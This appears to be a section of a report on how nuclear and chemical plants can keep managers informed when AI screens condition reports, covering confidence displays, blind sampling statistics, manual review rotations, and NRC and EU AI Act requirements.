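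Judging first takes about as long as screening without AI, so applying it to every report would cancel most of the time saved. Stein would reserve it for safety-significant conclusions. The plant shouldn't use the model's own severity label to decide which reports qualify. With the hypothetical screening model described earlier, people who judged only the flagged reports would read 780 a year and none of the 12 significant ones the model missed. Choosing reports by equipment, such as every report that names a safety pump, would avoid this.

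### Showing confidence and sources

A plant can show managers how sure the software is about each label. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, point out that people who know only a system's overall reliability can't easily tell when to follow its advice. In their test with simulated icing, pilots who saw a display of the system's changing confidence stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites another experiment in which a confidence score helped people match their trust to a model's accuracy.

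The benefit depends on the confidence score being accurate, and EPRI warned that the scores of screening models almost never are. Displaying the score would also do least to reveal the most dangerous errors, which are made with high confidence. For example, a manager could see the same 97 percent score for a correct label on a cracked sidewalk and a wrong label on a safety pump. Stein recommends also showing the assumptions behind a conclusion and how close the case came to a threshold, which would help with doubtful cases but not with confident mistakes.

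Links to source reports let a manager check the software's work. Explanations do not reliably help people do this, as the trial of biased AI with clinicians showed. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

If that finding applies to links, they should work well for single reports but badly for summaries. A manager who doubts the label on an oil leak can read the worker's three sentences in less than a minute. To check the statement "fourteen leaks, down from seventeen", she would have to open 31 reports, and the links still wouldn't lead her to leaks the software hadn't counted. A summary could at least link to a list of the reports it left out.

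Links to sources also help auditors, even if busy managers don't open them. When every finding is linked to its source, an auditor can compare many findings at once and notice, for example, that the model makes the same mistake whenever a certain relay comes up.

### Turning the software off for a while

*Adaptive automation* adjusts how much of a task it does as conditions change. It might take over when an operator is overloaded and hand work back later, partly to keep the operator in practice.

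*Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC by O'Hara and Higgins (2020), found only one study that directly tested whether temporarily returning an automated task to people helps them notice failures. In that study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people without professional flying experience steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engine monitoring for a while on a fixed schedule. A second group followed the same schedule, but the automation took over again only if they did the job poorly. For a third group, the monitoring stayed automated throughout. After a period of manual monitoring, people were about 66 percent better at detecting failures of the automation.

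A plant could copy the fixed schedule, though its managers don't need software that senses when they are overloaded. For example, it could turn off automated screening for one week each quarter. People would then screen about 760 reports a year by hand, and the plant would lose roughly 8 percent of its saving. Committee members would stay in practice, and managers would get a fresh sense of what is normal. Stein similarly proposes regular manual reviews, but says they work only if the organisation keeps the old tools and procedures available.

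It is uncertain whether this result would carry over to a plant committee, though. Participants in the experiment faced a failure soon after their manual spell, whereas a committee might wait 12 weeks. If three pumps leak over several months, a single manual week will probably include one leak at most. O'Hara and Higgins also list costs of switching back and forth, including interruptions, extra work and confusion about who is responsible. At a plant, both the software and the committee might miss a report that arrives on the afternoon of the changeover. O'Hara and Higgins caution that most research on adaptive automation used simplified systems and inexperienced people.

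### Blind sampling

EPRI's main safeguard is to check a random sample of the software's decisions. The software can handle a report alone when its confidence is high enough, but it still sends some of these reports through human screening, and the plant compares the two results. The sampling is *single-blind*, meaning the reviewers don't know which reports are in the sample. If they did, they might read those more carefully than usual, or assume that the software had already got them right.

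EPRI recommends a long-term sampling rate of 5 to 10 percent for reports that the software could have handled alone. New or recently changed systems need a higher rate. The method comes from factory quality control, and EPRI reports no trial of whether it keeps screening safe at a plant.

If all 12 of the significant reports that the hypothetical model missed in a year are open to sampling, a 5 percent sample has a 95 percent chance of missing each one. The chance of missing all 12 is 0.95^12, or 54 percent, so the chance of including at least one is 46 percent. The last column below applies the same method to three reports of leaking pumps, assuming 20,000 automatable reports a year.

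| Sample | Reports reviewed a year | Chance of including at least one of 12 missed reports | Chance of including at least two of three pump leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,000 | 46 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 2,000 | 72 percent | 2.8 percent |

Even the larger sample would include none of the missed reports in more than one year out of four. Reviewers who found one also couldn't infer much about the total. With a 5 percent sample, the chance of finding exactly one is 34 percent if the model misses 12 reports a year and 30 percent if it misses 36. The plant would need several years of results to tell whether the model was stable or had started missing three times as many reports. If the missed reports resemble each other, however, finding one could lead reviewers to the rest.

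Reviewers also have to recognise the error. At the 1 to 2 percent error rate that EPRI gives for people on important fields, they would get 10 to 20 of the 1,000 sampled reports wrong, while the sample would contain on average only 0.6 of a missed significant report. The plant therefore can't assume that the reviewer is right when the reviewer and the software disagree, and someone else has to decide.

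The blinding may not last long at a plant that automates much of its report screening. If committee members normally see only serious or unusual reports, they will probably guess why they have been given one about a cracked sidewalk.

A plant could find more errors for the same effort by sampling unevenly. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 reports concern safety equipment and contain half of the 12 missed reports. If reviewers sample 500 of those and 500 of the rest, they still read 1,000 reports, but the chance of including at least one missed report rises from 46 to about 85 percent. This example is not part of EPRI's advice, and the gain depends on knowing where errors matter most.

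Blind sampling does little to inform managers directly, because reviewers read the sampled reports while managers would normally receive only an accuracy figure. That figure could be excellent while managers know nothing about three leaking pumps. Each leak is minor, so the software's label is correct, and a reviewer's agreement counts as further evidence that the system works. As the table shows, the same committee is also very unlikely to see even two of the leaks through sampling.

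### Reading reports that nobody has selected

Managers can also read some of the original reports regularly. This is the most direct way to keep a sense of what is normal, and the only measure here that lets managers themselves notice something the software wasn't set up to detect. Nobody appears to have tested whether it improves managers' awareness, or how much they would have to read.

Going through every report is at least feasible, since the NRC expects its resident inspectors to do so. At 30 seconds each, the 190 reports in a typical week would take a manager about an hour and a half. Few managers would keep that up for long, and those who tried might skim without taking anything in.

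Random reading takes less time but is bad at revealing patterns. Reading every report about one important system may work better. Suppose 3 percent of reports concern the cooling water system. Three months of those would be about 74 reports, which would take 37 minutes to read and include all three pump leaks. If the manager read 74 reports chosen at random from the same three months, the chance of seeing all three leaks would be about one in 37,000.

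The manager has to choose the right system. Software that groups related reports could suggest where to look, but the choice would then depend on the filter again. The manager could avoid this by rotating through the most important systems or by asking engineers which equipment worries them.

### What the rules require

US nuclear plants are responsible for their corrective action programs whether people or software do the screening. The NRC's quality-assurance rules, in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, require plants to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. For a significant condition, the plant must also find the cause, act to prevent it from recurring, and report the matter to appropriate levels of management.

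That last duty keeps managers informed of serious problems, provided that the screening classifies them as serious. It doesn't require anyone to tell managers about minor ones, so three small leaks that the software correctly labels as minor might never trigger it.

To show what happened to a particular report, a plant needs a record of how the software was set up at the time. EPRI recommends storing the model version, confidence threshold, possible labels and input data for every automated decision. Without this information, an investigator might find a wrongly closed report but not know why the software closed it.

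The NRC's human-factors guidance is more relevant to situation awareness. NRC staff use *NUREG-0711* to review how designers plan for human operators. According to Stein, it calls for designers to justify what they automate and to show that operators can take over when automation fails. *NUREG-0700* covers the design of displays and controls, including how to present uncertainty. Stein wants the NRC to apply the same principles to its own reviewers' use of AI. A plant could also apply them to management digests, but neither document was written for that purpose.

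The NRC appears to have no specific rule for AI that screens condition reports. EPRI reports that the first such systems, installed between 2017 and 2019, received minimal regulatory scrutiny. By 2021, the NRC was planning a framework for AI in the industry, and early signs suggested that it would concentrate on operations and technology that directly affects the plant, not on administrative processes such as corrective action. The agency's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 deals largely with its own readiness, including staff skills and partnerships, and it has since begun to rewrite its AI strategy. Its inspectors can still judge a screening system by its results, such as whether the plant finds and fixes its problems.

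Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and override them. Skitka's and Bahner's experiments with students showed that awareness alone is weak protection. Being able to override a label helps more, but only for reports that reach the manager.

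Software that screens condition reports probably falls outside the high-risk rules in most cases. The Act lists safety components used in managing and operating the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating as high-risk. A component counts if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A tool that helps an office sort paperwork doesn't obviously meet that test. Software that closes reports on safety pumps without human review is a less clear case, because a wrong decision could leave a dangerous defect in place. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work and pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its reasoning.

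Most chemical plants don't supply any of the listed services, so their report-screening tools are even less likely to qualify as high-risk. AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, can be high-risk under a separate rule.

The high-risk rules aren't yet in force, even where they apply. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for uses on the Act's list, including those in Article 14, now begin on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now begin on August 2, 2028.
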